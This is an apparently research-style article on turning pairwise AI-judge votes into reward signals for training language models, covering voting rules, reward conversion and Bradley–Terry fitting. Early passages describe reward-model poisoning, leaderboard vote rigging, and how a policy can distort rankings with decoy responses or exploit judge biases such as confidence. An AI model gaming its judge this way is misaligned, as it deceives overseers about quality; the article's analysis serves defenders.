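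Ordinary quality checks may not reveal the damage. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports an experiment in which poisoned reward models were about as accurate on clean preference data as models trained without the poison. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists several defenses for stored datasets, but most of them target random errors, while an attacker can choose the labels that matter most.

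Public leaderboards have a similar weakness. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks on a site that ranks chatbots from users' pairwise votes. Adding a few hundred new votes to about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models could improve a model's rank. Attacks were far more efficient when they used votes on other models as well as the promoted one, because a model's rank also depends on its rivals' scores.

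### When the model supplies the candidates

The model in training writes the responses that the judge compares, so it can affect the result even if every vote is honest. The simplest way is by producing near-duplicates. If response A beats response B, every extra copy of B raises A's score under Copeland's and Borda's rules.

Adding a weak response can also change the order of the others. Suppose the model adds a response E to the worked example. E loses to A 15–0 and to both C and D 8–7, but beats B 9–6.

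| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A and B tied, then C and D tied | A, then B, C and D tied, then E |
| Borda | C, B, D, A | A, C, D, B, E |
| Slater | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D, E |
| Kemeny | B, C, D, A | C, D, A, E, B |
| Ranked pairs | C, D, A, B | C, D, A, E, B |

Under Borda, A rises from last place to first because it beats a weak response by a large margin. Under Kemeny, B falls from first to last because the result was close and its loss to E is enough to change it. Slater and ranked pairs keep the original four responses in the same order here, but adding other responses can change their results.

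Group-relative training doesn't directly teach the model to write such decoys. E's reward is below average under all five rules, so training makes E less likely, and E gets no credit for helping A. The distortion is a side effect, but it can still accumulate if the model often writes similar weak responses that keep helping the same kind of answer.

Ranked pairs prevents only part of this. Exact copies can't reorder the other responses if the margins are distinct, and neither can a response that loses to all the others. A new response that beats some of them can change their order, as when adding D to the other three moves C from last to first. Parkes and Xia's hardness result doesn't prevent this either, because the model can write such a response by chance, without solving any computational problem.

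A weakness in the judge is more dangerous than a decoy, because the response that exploits it receives the reward. If the judge always prefers responses that sound confident, the most confident-sounding response in a group wins every comparison 15–0. All five rules then put it first, and training makes confident responses more likely whether or not they are correct. A rule that resists tampering also makes this response harder to displace when it is wrong. Under Borda, moving it out of first place in a group of four can take as many as sixteen changed votes.

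No aggregation rule can remove such a consistent bias. A bias toward something a response either has or lacks, such as a stock phrase, stops affecting the rewards once every response has that feature. A bias toward length or confidence can keep affecting them, because one response can always be longer or more confident than the others. To detect the bias, a developer needs evidence from outside the votes, such as human checks or a second judge with different weaknesses.

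## How is a ranking turned into reward numbers?

After a rule has resolved the contradictions, a program still has to give each response a number. The choice of method can more than halve a response's advantage without changing the ranking. The table applies five methods to the worked example. The last column counts the majority verdicts whose winner gets a higher reward than the loser.

| Conversion | Scores of A, B, C, D | Advantages of A, B, C, D | Verdicts respected |
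|---|---|---|---|
| Wins minus losses | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.00, 1.00, −1.00, −1.00 | 3 of 6 |
| Wins minus losses without "D over A" | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 | 5 of 6 |
| Even spacing in Slater's order | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 5 of 6 |
| Sum of margins | −3, 1, 3, −1 | −1.34, 0.45, 1.34, −0.45 | 3 of 6 |
| Sum of margins without "D over A" | 10, 1, 3, −14 | 1.14, 0.11, 0.34, −1.60 | 4 of 6 |

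Liu and colleagues delete the overruled verdicts and then reward each response with its wins minus its losses. For comparison, they also had a judge rank the whole group at once and spaced the rewards evenly from 1 to −1. With four responses, the evenly spaced rewards are 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1, and they lead to the same advantages as win-minus-loss rewards of 3, 1, −1 and −3. The group-relative formula standardizes the rewards, so only the relative sizes of the gaps matter.

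B's advantage falls from 1.00 to 0.63 to 0.45 in the first three rows, although its own wins and losses stay the same. Moving A and D further apart increases the standard deviation, which reduces B's share of the total spread.

One of Liu and colleagues' baselines fits a statistical model, Plackett–Luce, to estimate each response's strength, and uses the logarithm of the strength as the reward. For pairwise data, this model is equivalent to Bradley–Terry. A response with no wins gets a strength of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Every consistent group without ties contains such a response, so this method requires choosing a cutoff, which determines how far the last response's reward falls below the others.

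### Deleting or reversing an overruled verdict

A program can reverse "D over A" instead of deleting it. All six verdicts then fit the order A, B, C, D, and the items' wins minus losses are 3, 1, −1 and −3. When every pair has a winner, reversing every overruled verdict and scoring wins minus losses gives evenly spaced rewards. A developer who assigns evenly spaced rewards to positions in a full order is therefore in effect reversing the overruled verdicts, perhaps without noticing.

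Liu and colleagues argue that deleting a doubtful verdict is safer than reversing it, and deletion did slightly better in their training runs. The better choice depends on the probability q that the overruled verdict was wrong. If a verdict that agrees with the ranking counts as +1 and one that contradicts it counts as −1, the expected value of the correct verdict is 2q − 1. Reversal uses +1 and deletion uses 0, so deletion is closer to the expected value when q is below 75%.

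In Liu and colleagues' simulation, which assumes independent errors, 76% of the overruled verdicts were wrong in groups of eight responses and 92% in groups of twelve. By this measure, deletion and reversal are about equally good for groups of eight, and reversal is better for groups of twelve. In the worked example, with one vote per pair and a judge that is right 80% of the time, "D over A" has a 65% chance of being wrong, so deletion is better there.

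Deletion can also create ties between responses that the ranking separates. Kemeny's order is B, C, D, A, which contradicts the verdicts "A over B" and "A over C". Deleting those two verdicts leaves wins minus losses of 2 for B, 0 for C, and −1 for both D and A. D and A get the same reward, although the judge preferred D to A by 14–1 and the program kept that verdict. Even spacing would give D an advantage of −0.45 and A an advantage of −1.34.

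In a cycle of three responses, deleting a comparison is no more cautious than reversing it, because both give the same rewards after standardization. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Deleting "Z over X" gives X, Y and Z scores of 1, 0 and −1, and reversing it gives them 2, 0 and −2. Standardizing turns both sets of scores into +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

### Preserving both order and gaps

Wang and colleagues set two requirements for rewards. Order preservation means that the better of two responses gets the higher reward, and margin awareness means that the difference between their rewards is proportional to the difference in quality. They prove that rewards equal to the true quality, apart from a constant shift and a positive scale factor, give exactly the same advantages as the true quality would.

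In the worked example, deletion and even spacing preserve the order best, matching five of the six verdicts. Raw wins minus losses match only three, and they give C and D the same reward even though the vote between them was 13–2.

The gaps match the votes poorly. After deletion, the largest gap is the 4 points by which A leads D, even though the judge preferred D to A 14 times out of 15. A is 3 points above C, partly because of an 8–7 vote between them, while C is only 1 point above D despite beating it 13–2.

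Wang and colleagues argue that counting wins satisfies margin awareness because a much better response beats more rivals. But if a judge ranks four responses consistently, the win counts are always 3, 2, 1 and 0, whether the responses are nearly equal or very different. Taking the majority of many votes makes this pattern more likely, because it removes the occasional upsets that would show two responses are close.

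Suppose that X beats Y 8–7 and both beat Z 14–1. An order treats these results as the same kind of statement: one response is better than another. The conversions then give:

| Reward | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of wins | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Sum of margins | +0.76 | +0.65 | −1.41 |

With win counts, training ignores Y. With margins, it makes Y almost as much more likely as X.

Margins reflect gaps in quality only if the judge's answers vary more on close pairs. If the judge always repeats its answer, every pair is 15–0 and the margins contain no more information than the wins. Summing margins can also change the order. In the worked example, the sums put C above B even after "D over A" is deleted, which contradicts both the verdict and the ranking.

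Wang and colleagues' other method scores each response by how many fixed reference responses it beats. With eight references, four responses might score 8, 7, 7 and 1. The scores can reflect that the last response is much worse, even when the judge is perfectly consistent. But two responses that beat the same number of references tie, even if the judge would prefer one in a direct comparison. Such ties may become more common as training improves the model and more of its responses beat every reference.

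### What standardizing does

Standardizing removes the overall size of the differences. Suppose a judge prefers A to B to C to D, with a vote of 8–7 on every pair. The sums of margins are 3, 1, −1 and −3. If every vote were 15–0 instead, the sums would be 45, 15, −15 and −45, but the advantages would be the same. After standardizing, margins can show which gaps within a group are large, but not whether the whole group is close. If the program subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the 8–7 group's advantages would be one fifteenth as large as the 15–0 group's.

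*RecurSE* (2026), a method for training AI judges, also relies on the fact that rescaling or shifting all the rewards has no effect. But its conclusion that only the relative ranking within the group matters is too strong, because the advantages of X, Y and Z differ between the two rows above even though the ranking is the same.

A judge that picks winners at random can move the model as strongly as one that detects real differences. Comparing every pair of four responses gives six wins, which can't be split equally without ties. Standardizing the win counts therefore gives advantages with an average square of 1, whatever the judge answered. Random advantages tend to cancel out over many prompts, but they make each update noisier.

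Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* that an order is guaranteed to survive score errors of up to a given size only if the smallest nonzero gap between scores is more than twice that size. They also bound the error in the standardized rewards, and this bound grows as the group's standard deviation shrinks. They studied a small model learning to imitate a larger one, with a separate network scoring its responses. Under the existing training method, about 8.5% of groups had a standard deviation below 15% of the overall standard deviation.

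Their solution includes training the scoring network to space its scores like evenly sampled points of a normal distribution, which are close together in the middle and further apart at the ends. A developer could space the rewards for a ranking the same way. With eight responses, the standardized gap between first and second place would rise from 0.44 under even spacing to 0.70, while the gap between fourth and fifth would fall from 0.44 to 0.34. This spacing makes sense if the model writes many average responses and few very good or bad ones. But like even spacing, it fixes the gaps in advance.

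The size of the rewards matters again if the program adds other terms before standardizing. Agarwal and colleagues add a safety reward of 0 to 3 from the comparisons to a format reward of 0 to 2, and subtract a penalty for turns longer than 400 tokens. Suppose the judge declares all four attempts tied, so each gets 1.5, and all have perfect format. If one attempt has a turn of 420 tokens, its penalty is only 0.05, but this is the only difference in the group. Standardizing therefore gives that attempt an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58. That is lower than the −1.34 an attempt gets for losing all three comparisons in a consistent group.

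This may also explain why Wang and colleagues, who multiplied win counts by factors from 0.05 to 10, found that performance was fairly stable up to 0.5 but declined above 1. They suggest that large factors amplify noise and make the normalization unstable. But standardizing cancels any factor that applies to the whole reward, apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the denominator. In runs where the model writes out its reasoning, they also add a format reward of 0 or 1, which a large factor makes almost irrelevant. If the test used such runs, this is a simpler explanation.

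### Ties in the rewards

When three responses form a cycle, Copeland's rule gives each an advantage of zero, while any forced order gives them +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the program picks the order at random, each response's expected advantage is still zero, so forcing an order only adds noise. The zeros are better unless the margins show which verdict to overrule.

The program also needs a rule for counting ties that the judge itself declares. Suppose X beats Y, and Z ties with both. If each tie earns half a point, as in Agarwal and colleagues' method, X gets an advantage of +1.22, Z gets 0 and Y gets −1.22. Scoring by wins minus losses gives the same advantages. If only wins count, Z and Y both get −0.71, because a tie then counts the same as a loss.

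Ties don't necessarily make the updates smaller. If seven of eight responses tie and the last one is slightly worse, the worst response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. With evenly spaced rewards, the worst response would get only −1.53.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions, with eight responses per question. Their judges checked each response against a list of criteria instead of comparing pairs. Replacing true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings and the share of completely tied groups in seven. Models trained on ratings scored higher than those trained on verdicts in seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge, but in only three of eight with the weaker one.

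However, fewer ties did not always lead to a better model. In one medical setting, asking the judge for a verdict without an explanation raised the share of tied pairs from 35% to 69% and the share of completely tied groups from 6% to 39%. More than a third of the groups therefore provided no signal early in training, yet the trained model scored 0.262 on the HealthBench benchmark, compared with 0.261 when the judge explained its verdict first. Breaking ties is therefore useful only if the judge can detect a real difference between the responses.

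### Training on ranks alone

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, deliberately discard the gaps between rewards. They argue that reward models learn from pairwise preferences, so their scores are better at showing which response is better than by how much. Their method ranks the G responses in a group by score and assigns evenly spaced advantages directly, without standardizing:

advantage = 2 − 4 × (rank − 1) / (G − 1)

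For four responses, this gives rewards of 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. GPT-5 judged responses from models trained on the same reward model's scores, with either this method or ordinary GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write summaries, this method won 52–61% of comparisons at every checkpoint and sampling temperature tested. In general chat, it won 46–59% and fell below half in 5 of the 24 tests. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

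Part of this speed may come from larger updates. Standardized advantages have an average square of 1, while these evenly spaced ones have an average square of 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)), or 1.71 for the groups of eight in the experiments. They are therefore about 1.3 times as large as they would be if standardized. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that larger updates also move the model away from its starting point faster. A comparison with standardized ranks would separate the effect of discarding the gaps from that of the larger updates.

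Their results also concern a reward model's scores, which always form a consistent order, not inconsistent votes from a judge. Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs need the vote margins to determine which verdicts to overrule, so a developer who wants rank-based rewards should still use the margins to build the ranking.

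## Does the cleaning survive when a reward model is fitted?

The cleaning often survives only in part. Fitting a reward model to cleaned verdicts applies a second aggregation rule, because the fit also turns many verdicts into one set of scores. If the dataset keeps the vote counts, the fit can change the order that the first rule produced. If the dataset keeps only the winners, that order is more likely to survive, but the votes no longer determine how far apart the rewards are.

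### The standard fit acts as Borda's rule

Suppose that each response has its own score, free to take any value, and that the judge compares every pair N times. At the best Bradley–Terry scores, the derivative of the total penalty with respect to each score is zero, which gives for every response X:

sum over rivals Y of N × P(X beats Y) = votes that X won

The left side is the number of votes that the scores predict for X. The fit therefore matches each response's vote total, regardless of which rivals it won those votes against. A response with more votes always gets a higher score. Suppose X won more votes than Y but its score was no higher. The model would give X no better a chance than Y against any third response, and at most an even chance against Y. X's predicted total then couldn't exceed Y's, which contradicts the match with the actual totals.

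Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this result and point out that ordering by total votes is Borda's rule. It still holds if the developer discourages large scores by adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of their squares. Procaccia and colleagues show that the fit then satisfies:

average win rate in the votes = λ × score + average win rate that the scores predict

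A larger λ pulls the scores towards zero without changing their order.

In the worked example, the fitted scores are 0.10 for C, 0.03 for B, −0.03 for D and −0.10 for A. They give D a 52% chance of beating A, although D won 14 of the 15 comparisons between them. Fitting a reward model to uncleaned votes therefore already resolves every cycle by Borda's rule. If a cycle is perfectly balanced, the scores tie, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect random variation in training to put one response slightly ahead.

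The result also applies when votes depend on something the reward model can't see, such as which criterion the judge applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted reward models to a dataset in which half of the comparisons are about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model fitted to the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher on 4% of these prompts, compared with 25% for the model fitted to both halves.

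Their alternative gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one number. Judging responses by the bottom of that range lowered the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66% instead of 68%. This approach keeps in the reward model the disagreement that cleaning would remove beforehand.

### Fitting cleaned votes can change the order

Suppose a developer cleans the worked example with Slater's rule and deletes all fifteen votes between D and A. The majorities on the other five pairs fit the order A, B, C, D. But a Bradley–Terry fit to the remaining 75 votes puts C above B, although the judge preferred B to C by 11–4. The scores are 0.77 for A, 0.12 for C, 0.04 for B and −0.93 for D. The equivalence with Borda isn't exact when some pairs are missing, but the fit still depends on total wins, and C's 13–2 win over D outweighs its loss to B.

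Kemeny's order does survive on the same votes. The developer deletes the votes on A against B and A against C, and the fit to the other sixty votes returns B, C, D, A. B is 0.29 above C, C is 0.87 above D, and D is 2.64 above A. But a developer can't rely on this, because the fit isn't constrained to keep the order that the aggregation rule chose.

Recording only the winner of each pair protects the cleaned order better. Ge and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to majority verdicts, without vote counts, ranks responses in agreement with every verdict if such an order exists and the model can express it. Spreading the scores further apart in that order brings the training loss arbitrarily close to zero, whereas an order that contradicts any verdict keeps the loss from approaching zero. If the developer reverses the overruled verdicts, the cleaned order agrees with every verdict in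 the dataset, so the theorem applies. The theorem assumes that training does not penalize large scores.

### Why cleaned verdicts leave the scale open

For a single pair, a 9–6 vote gives a fitted gap of log 1.5, or 0.41, and a 14–1 vote gives log 14, or 2.64. If the dataset instead records each result as one win, the best-fitting gap is infinite in both cases, because a larger gap always makes the recorded win more probable and no recorded loss limits it.

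The general condition for finite scores comes from Ernst Zermelo (1929) and Lester Ford (1957), according to *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021). It uses a graph with an arrow from response X to response Y if X won at least one vote against Y. The graph is strongly connected if a chain of arrows leads from every response to every other. The fit has a unique finite solution, apart from a constant added to every score, exactly when the graph is strongly connected (*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, 2022).

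If a group of responses has beaten the others and never lost to them, raising all the group's scores equally makes those wins more probable without affecting any other comparison, so no finite scores fit best. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan (2000) describe how some fitted win probabilities then become exactly 0 or 1.

Repeated votes often satisfy the condition, because an inconsistent judge gives both responses in a pair some wins. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a lower bound on the chance that this happens for every pair:

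1 − n(n − 1) × (κ/(1 + κ))^L

Here n is the number of responses, L is the number of votes per pair, and κ is the odds that the best response beats the worst. With four responses and κ = 4, the bound is 58% for fifteen votes per pair and 98.5% for thirty.

With one verdict per pair, the condition holds only if some cycle runs through all the responses. In the worked example, single verdicts give finite scores: A and B score equally, 1.10 above C and D. If the developer deletes "D over A" to remove the contradiction, no cycle remains, so no finite fit exists.

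Something else must then set the scale, here the penalty on squared scores. With this penalty, a plain win gives a gap of 2.1 if λ is 0.1 and 3.9 if λ is 0.01, whether the original vote was 9–6 or 14–1. If the developer deletes "D over A" and fits the five remaining plain wins, A leads D by 4.5 when λ is 0.1 and by 9.1 when λ is 0.01.

*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) instead alters the win counts so that the graph is always strongly connected. A simple change of this kind adds half a vote to each side. A plain win then becomes 1.5–0.5, but every plain win still has the same gap, log 3 or 1.10.

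A neural network scores all responses with shared parameters, so the score of one response also depends on verdicts about similar ones. Training may also stop long before the scores grow very large. These limits affect ordinary, uncleaned datasets too. As Procaccia and colleagues note, each response in a stored dataset may appear in only one comparison, and one comparison can't satisfy the condition by itself.

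The relative sizes of the gaps still affect group-relative training, and the overall scale matters if training weighs the reward against something else, such as a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A developer who stores only the winners of repeated votes therefore loses useful information.

Vote counts still don't show how strongly people prefer a response. Suppose two annotators each follow a Bradley–Terry model and X beats Y in 75% of their combined votes. Both may prefer X by 1.10, or one may be indifferent while the other prefers X by an enormous amount. The average preference for X is much larger in the second case, even though the vote share is the same. Procaccia and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity to prove that no method can always recover the average preference, even with unlimited votes.

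### When the reward depends on features

A real reward model calculates each response's score from features of the text, which can make some orders impossible. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. They prove that a broad class of fits, including Bradley–Terry and most others with a convex penalty, can give the response every voter prefers a lower reward than the alternative. This violates Pareto, which the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies when each response's score can be set independently and every pair has the same number of votes.

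Their example uses six responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that four are enough. The version below uses length and accuracy as features, measured relative to response Y.

| Response | Length | Accuracy | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.005 | −0.002 |

Two voters value both accuracy and brevity but give accuracy three times as much weight, so they rank the responses W, X, Z, Y. A third voter cares only about brevity and ranks them Z, Y, X, W. All three prefer Z to Y, because Z is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate.

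The Bradley–Terry fit gives length a weight of 0.34 and accuracy a weight of 0.19. Compared with Y, Z loses 0.0034 in reward for being shorter and gains only 0.001 for being more accurate, so its reward is lower. Disputes over W and X largely determine the weights because those responses differ greatly from Y and Z. Y and Z are so similar that ranking them incorrectly adds only about 0.001 to the penalty for each vote, compared with a tie.

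Cleaning solves the problem in this example. The majority verdicts fit the order W, X, Z, Y, which a weighted sum can express, so a reward model fitted only to those verdicts recovers that order. But Ge and colleagues prove that if rewards must be weighted sums, every rule that uses only majority verdicts violates Pareto for some other set of votes.

The proof by Ge and colleagues uses four features and nine responses. Eight of the responses have a value of +1 or −1 on one feature and zero on the rest. The ninth has 1/5 on all four and beats every other response by majority. Its reward is one fifth of the sum of the feature weights, so it is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight. One of the other eight has a reward equal to that largest absolute weight, so it must rank above the ninth. For each response that could do so, Ge and colleagues construct five voters who produce the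 same majority verdicts but unanimously prefer the ninth response to it. A rule that uses only the majority verdicts gives the same ranking for each of these sets of voters, so for at least one set it ranks a response above the ninth even though every voter prefers the ninth.

### Copeland and Kemeny with limited features

To satisfy Pareto, a rule therefore also needs information about which verdicts were unanimous. Ge and colleagues propose one such rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that can go there, given the features, the places already filled and every unanimous verdict. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, can quickly check whether a response can go in a given place.

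The rule satisfies Pareto, ranks a response first if most voters do, and agrees with every majority verdict whenever the reward model can express an order that does so. But like ordinary Copeland, it fails reinforcement. It also chooses only an order, which many different sets of weights can produce.

Kemeny's rule can be restricted to the orders the features allow, picking the one that contradicts the fewest votes. This version still satisfies reinforcement but violates Pareto. Ge and colleagues show this with an example of twenty responses, seven features and six voters. To match the majority verdicts, the first feature would need more weight than the second, the second more than the third, and so on, with the seventh needing more than the first. No set of weights can do this, so the rule must break one of the seven requirements.

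Breaking any one of six of them reverses three 5–1 verdicts and contradicts twelve extra votes. Breaking the other reverses only one verdict, a unanimous one, and contradicts six extra votes, so the rule overrules the unanimous verdict. Ge and colleagues also tried excluding orders that contradict a unanimous verdict, but the rule then no longer satisfies reinforcement.

Kemeny's rule satisfies both properties when there are no features. A developer who chooses it for that reason can't assume that a reward model that contradicts as few votes as possible will satisfy them too.

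### Do larger models or better data help?

A more flexible reward model can express more orders, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. For degree d, their example uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is eight for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

Two voters each want more of a different feature, and one voter has twice the weight of the other. They disagree on every pair of responses except one, in which the better response has slightly more of both features. Hollender and Kraiczy position the other responses so that the best-fitting polynomial falls as either feature rises and therefore ranks this pair in the wrong order.

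They extend the Pareto result to small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided the parameters are suitably bounded. The responses in these proofs are chosen to suit the model, so the proofs don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Large reward models may rarely violate Pareto, but being nonlinear doesn't guarantee that they satisfy it.

Another of their examples has only one judge, who cares ten times as much about accuracy as about length. Response P is longer than Q but equally accurate, and R is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate than Q. If the differences between R and Q are small enough, the judge ranks the responses P, R, Q, and the three verdicts are consistent. But if the developer limits the overall size of the weights, the fitted model puts almost all the weight on length, because that best explains P's two wins, and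 it ranks R below Q. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect, so the same error can occur even after perfect cleaning.

Hollender and Kraiczy therefore look at which comparisons the dataset contains. A comparison has more influence if its two responses are far apart in the feature space or if many other comparisons point in the same direction. They prove that a weighted-sum reward can satisfy Pareto even for responses outside the dataset. The proof covers an idealized case in which the responses in every comparison are equally far apart and the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions, and it needs some further assumptions. Even in this case, the reward can contradict an order that agrees with every majority.

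This would be hard to achieve in practice, because the responses come from a language model and may differ mostly in a few ways, such as length. But a developer could give more weight to rare kinds of comparison. Adding more of the common kind would make the imbalance worse.

### Fitting a different rule directly

Instead of cleaning first, a developer can change the penalty so that the fit itself approximates another rule. Lanctot and colleagues do this for Kemeny's rule with soft Condorcet optimization, which minimizes a smoothed count of contradicted votes. For each vote, the penalty is:

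1 / (1 + exp((score of winner − score of loser)/τ))

The temperature τ determines how sharply the penalty changes when the scores cross. The penalty is close to 0 when the winner's score is far above the loser's and close to 1 when it is far below. By contrast, the Bradley–Terry penalty keeps growing as the contradiction gets larger, so one badly contradicted vote can outweigh several others.

The difference matters for the earlier vote on three colors, in which a majority preferred blue but Borda put red first. Lanctot and colleagues tested the same pattern of votes and found that the Bradley–Terry fit put red first, while soft Condorcet optimization put blue first. They also prove that when soft Condorcet optimization reaches its lowest total penalty, a response that beats every rival gets the highest score allowed.

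A test on 865 sets of votes from a public archive, each with two to ten candidates, compared the method's rankings with exact Kemeny rankings. The average share of pairs in a different order ranged from 0 for two or three candidates to 4.3% for six. With ten candidates it was 2.3%, or about one pair out of 45. These small errors occur because the penalty isn't convex, so the usual step-by-step search for the best scores can stop at a solution that is only locally best.

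A convex alternative in the same paper avoids this problem but ranks red first again. The theorem by Ge and colleagues suggests a similar conflict, since it covers convex penalties but not a direct count of contradicted votes.

Soft Condorcet optimization doesn't solve the problem of scale either. The total penalty can keep falling as the scores move apart, so Lanctot and colleagues restrict the scores to a range from 0 to 100. In the worked example, with τ = 1, the best scores are about 100 for B, 67 for C, 34 for D and 0 for A. These scores follow Kemeny's order, but the gaps between them are nearly equal even though the margins between neighbors are 7, 11 and 13.

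The experiments also gave each candidate its own score. Lanctot and colleagues leave applying the method to language model training for future work. The method could have the same Pareto problem as Kemeny's rule in a model that calculates rewards from features.

Procaccia and colleagues instead reweight the comparisons to reduce the effect of near-duplicates. A response's weight is the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. The fit multiplies each comparison's penalty by the weights of both responses. A near-duplicate takes most of its weight from the original, so together they count for about as much as the original did alone.

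If A, B and D from the worked example each have a weight of one third, the weighted win rates are 61% for D, 46% for A and 43% for B. Replacing B with three exact copies, each with a weight of one ninth, leaves the order as D, A, B, whereas the standard fit would change it to A, D, B.

The case study used descriptions of Paris as responses. When near-duplicates were added, the topic with the highest average reward under the standard fit changed from romance to art, while the averages under the weighted fit stayed roughly the same.

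The weighted fit still ranks responses by a weighted average win rate, so it can overrule majorities just as Borda does. The developer also has to choose a measure of similarity and define the set of possible responses. Procaccia and colleagues measured similarity with the text's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and got similar results with several definitions of the set. They chose the case study to show that near-duplicates can cause a problem, and they leave open how often this happens in real datasets.

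## What have training experiments shown?

In training experiments, rewards based on comparing responses have usually produced better models than rewards based on scoring each response separately. The evidence that removing cycles improves the results further is much weaker. Most reported gains are about one benchmark point, hardly more than the typical difference between two runs of the same method. Few experiments compare two aggregation rules on the same votes.

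### Stored datasets

The OpenAssistant project used ranked pairs to merge human rankings before fitting its reward models. Kilcher and colleagues then used a reward model to train a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. This model had a higher chat rating than a version that had only learned from example replies (1068 versus 979), but a lower score on a coding test (0.15 versus 0.20). Two other scores were nearly the same for both versions.

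These results are no evidence for or against ranked pairs, because the project didn't fit another reward model to rankings merged by a different rule. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the results were mixed because the reward model learned from replies written by volunteers, but during training it had to score replies written by a language model.

In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, an earlier version of their 2026 paper, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used three small AI judges to choose training data. For each of 5,000 prompts, they combined the judges' votes on eight responses, removed cycles with the Eades, Lin and Smyth heuristic, and selected the top-ranked response. This is roughly Kemeny's rule, because the heuristic works on the combined votes. They trained two models to imitate the selected responses, and a separate reward model scored the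 trained models on four sets of prompts.

| Response chosen for training | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.07 | 62.37 |
| Random | 66.14 | 61.30 |
| Longest | 66.65 | 62.52 |
| ContraSolver | 66.66 | 62.35 |
| Three judges, cycles removed | 67.17 | 63.00 |

The paper prints 62.85 and 63.50 for the last two Mistral averages, but the four scores behind them average 62.35 and 63.00. ContraSolver, a 2024 method that resolves contradictions in one model's preferences, did no better here than choosing the longest response, even though it used the much larger Qwen2-72B as its judge. Training on the three judges' choices with cycles removed beat training on the longest responses by about half a point for both models. Hu and colleagues didn't train on the three judges' choices with the cycles left in, so the gain may come from combining judges rather than from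 removing the cycles.

A related test without training did isolate the effect of removing cycles. Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question in five benchmarks, and the same three judges chose the best one.

| Way of choosing the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most votes in the pairwise comparisons | 53.73 |
| Combined votes, cycles left in | 54.87 |
| Combined votes, cycles removed | 56.05 |

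A rule close to Kemeny's beat choosing the answer with the most votes, which is Borda's rule, by 2.3 points. Removing cycles raised the score on every benchmark, by 0.7 to 1.5 points. With each of four judges working alone, it raised the average score by 0.9 to 2.0 points. The largest of these gains, Qwen2-72B's, came mostly from one benchmark of 164 programming problems, where its choices solved 13 more problems after cycles were removed. Its average gain on the other four benchmarks was less than half a point.

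This is better evidence for removing cycles than the fine-tuning results are. But it only concerns how a rule picks the winner, and group-relative training also depends on how the rule orders the other nine answers.

In another test by Hu and colleagues, however, Kemeny's rule did worse than a rule based on pairwise majorities, which shows that contradicting the fewest votes doesn't guarantee the most accurate ranking. The researchers ranked thirty chatbots separately on each question and then merged the rankings across questions. With four large judges and cycles removed, the merged ranking's correlation with the benchmark's own ranking was 0.71 under Kemeny's rule and 0.77 under the majority rule. The majority rule was ahead in all 18 configurations of judges, although these shared many of the same judgments.

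### Removing cycles during training

Liu and colleagues removed cycles from the judgments during training. They used 1,000 Chinese and English prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, and Qwen3-32B compared every pair of responses once. They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and Qwen3-8B with a related algorithm, GSPO. Other AI judges then scored the trained models on Arena-Hard and WritingBench.

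The first version of their paper, from October 2025, searched for the smallest set of verdicts to delete and reported these scores:

| Reward | Arena-Hard, 14B | Arena-Hard, 8B | WritingBench, 14B | WritingBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.0 | 49.0 | 7.95 | 7.66 |
| Separate scores from 1 to 10 | 48.5 | 50.0 | 8.18 | 7.89 |
| One ranking of the whole group | 49.7 | 50.8 | 8.26 | 8.08 |
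| Raw win rate | 51.4 | 51.8 | 8.40 | 8.37 |
| Elo ratings | 51.8 | 51.1 | 8.39 | 8.20 |
| Cleaned graph | 52.7 | 52.3 | 8.42 | 8.32 |

Switching from separate scores to raw win rates raised the larger model's Arena-Hard score by 2.9 points and the smaller model's by 1.8. Removing cycles added another 1.3 and 0.5 points, respectively. On WritingBench, removing cycles made almost no difference for the larger model, and the smaller model did slightly better with the cycles left in.

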